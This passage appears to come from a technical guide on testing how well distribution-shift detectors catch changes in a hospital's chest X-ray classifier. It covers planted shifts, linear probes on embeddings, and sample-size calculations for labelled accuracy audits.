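A hospital can test what its detectors miss by creating shifts on purpose. It needs X-rays that the classifier didn't train on, labeled with diagnoses and other features. Radiologists first list the features they consider relevant to the diagnosis, such as the texture of an opacity, fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, along with possible shortcuts, such as markers and scanner types. Concept-bottleneck detection needs similar labels for training, but a smaller labeled set may be enough for this test.

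The hospital then draws batches in which one feature is more or less common than in the reference set. It should vary the feature within each diagnosis, so that the share of patients with pneumonia stays the same. Otherwise the output test may detect the change in diagnoses and appear to detect the feature. If the feature determines the diagnosis, the two can't be varied separately, and the hospital should record the result as a test of label shift.

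Next it changes the relation between two features without changing how common either is. Let p₁₁ be the share of X-rays with both features, p₀₀ the share with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only the first or only the second. The new shares are

p₁₁ − δ, p₀₀ − δ, p₁₀ + δ and p₀₁ + δ

The first feature still appears in a fraction p₁₁ + p₁₀ of the X-rays because the two changes cancel, and the second feature's frequency stays the same for the same reason. The two-bit example is this kind of shift with δ = 0.175. A monitor that passes every test on single features could still fail a test on this kind of shift.

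For each planted shift, the hospital runs every detector on many batches of several sizes and counts the alarms. Wijaya and colleagues used eight batch sizes between 10 and 10,000 and three strengths of shift, a reasonable design to follow. With 200 runs per setting, an alarm rate of 5 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a rate of 7 percent would not show that a detector had any power. The hospital also needs runs without a shift to check the false-alarm rate.

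The main result is the smallest batch size at which each detector finds each shift 80 percent of the time. If the hospital collects 500 X-rays a month and its monitor needs 6,000 to detect a change in fluid around the lungs, the monitor is of little use for that feature. Because the X-rays have diagnoses, the hospital can also compute the classifier's accuracy on every batch with a planted shift and see which missed shifts are harmful. The studies with the clearest failures of output tests did not report this.

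A rare combination may have too few examples to fill a batch without repeats. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 labelled X-rays, of which 50 (2.5 percent) have an opacity but no marker. A batch of 1,000 in which this group makes up 20 percent needs 200 of them, so each would appear four times on average. A kernel test may respond to the copies instead of the shift. If the marker matches every diagnosis, the hospital has no such X-rays and would have to get them from elsewhere or edit images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Editing can leave traces that make a planted shift too easy to detect.

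### What a probe can add

When a detector misses a planted shift, the hospital can look for the reason by testing whether a linear classifier, called a linear probe, can predict the feature from the model's embeddings. The hospital has to measure the probe's accuracy on patients it wasn't fitted to, because with 1,024 numbers per embedding and 1,000 training X-rays, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones.

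A successful probe shows that the embedding contains information about the feature. The detector may still miss a change in the feature, for instance because it reduces the embedding to 64 components that leave the feature out. In that case, a better test on the same embedding may be enough, and retraining the last layer could let the classifier use the feature. The probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the feature. If most patients with fluid around the lungs also have pneumonia, a probe for fluid could be detecting pneumonia. Fitting and testing the probe separately within each diagnosis avoids this.

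A failed probe shows only that this type of classifier could not recover the feature from this many examples. If a probe correctly classifies 200 of 400 new X-rays, half of which have the feature, its true accuracy is probably below 55 percent. A linear probe, like the linear oracle, can miss a feature that a nonlinear one would find, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel might still detect a change in how common that feature is.

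The hospital can strengthen the evidence by adding training examples, trying a nonlinear classifier and running the same probe on an independent encoder. If the probe works on the independent encoder but every version of it fails on the monitored model, the model has probably weakened or discarded the feature, and a second detector is the better remedy. If the probe fails on both, the feature may be hard to see in the X-rays, or its labels may be unreliable.

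Planted shifts and probes can test only features that someone has listed, but the next harmful change may involve a sign of disease that radiologists haven't yet recognised.

### How many labels does an audit need?

Labels avoid this problem because they reveal errors whatever their cause. Suppose the classifier was 95 percent accurate at validation and the hospital wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 90 percent. The hospital picks n new X-rays at random, has radiologists label them, and raises an alarm if accuracy in the sample is too low.

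For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard errors below 95 percent. To detect the fall 80 percent of the time, the threshold must also be 0.84 standard errors above 90 percent. The 5-point gap has to be large enough for both. If a₀ is the old accuracy and a₁ the new one, this gives

n ≈ [(1.645 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.84 √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₀ − a₁)]²

For a₀ = 0.95 and a₁ = 0.90, the expression in square brackets is (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300) / 0.05, or about 12.2, so n is about 150. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly larger n because the number of errors must be whole. With 150 labels and an alarm at 13 or more errors, the power is 75 percent. Exceeding 80 percent takes 169 labels, with an alarm at 14 or more errors.

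The calculation doesn't use the model's representation, so the same 150 labels would reveal a failed shortcut, a new disease or a change in grading policy, provided that it lowered accuracy by 5 points and the radiologists applied the current policy. The number of labels needed depends strongly on the size of the drop in accuracy.

| Accuracy falls from 95 percent to | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
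| 80 percent | 22 |
| 90 percent | 150 |
| 93 percent | 820 |
| 94 percent | 3,100 |

Overall accuracy can hide a serious problem. In the heart clinic example, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 80 to 50 percent. If the classifier made no other errors, its overall accuracy fell only from 98 to 95 percent, and a random audit would need about 190 labels to detect the drop. An audit of positive predictions alone would need about 13 labels. Detecting a rise in missed cases takes more labels. To detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier finds, the hospital needs about 69 patients with pneumonia. If 5 percent of patients have it, the hospital must label about 1,400 random X-rays to find that many.

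Errors in the labels also increase the number of labels the audit needs. If radiologists mislabel 3 percent of X-rays at random, the apparent accuracy of a two-class model falls from 92.3 to 87.6 percent instead of from 95 to 90, and the audit needs about 230 labels. Radiologists should read the X-rays without seeing the classifier's predictions, or they may repeat its mistakes.

Whether a hospital can spare the time for an audit depends mostly on how quickly it wants the answer. If one reading takes five minutes, 150 readings take 12.5 hours. An audit every three months would then take 50 hours of a radiologist's time a year, and a weekly audit would take 650 hours.

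A slow audit leaves errors uncorrected for longer. If the hospital labels 12 X-rays a week and each label depends on a diagnosis that arrives four weeks later, the first 150 labels after a fall in accuracy would take about 16 weeks to complete. At 100 X-rays a day, a 5-point fall would by then have caused more than 500 additional errors. Labelling 50 a week would shorten the wait to seven weeks, but the delay in diagnosis means it could never be less than four.

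A detector that needs no labels can respond within that time, so it is useful even to a hospital that can afford regular audits. An alarm can justify immediately labelling more X-rays, ideally from the group of patients that seems to have changed. But the hospital should keep labelling a random sample when there is no alarm, because audits done only after alarms will miss the same shifts as the detector.
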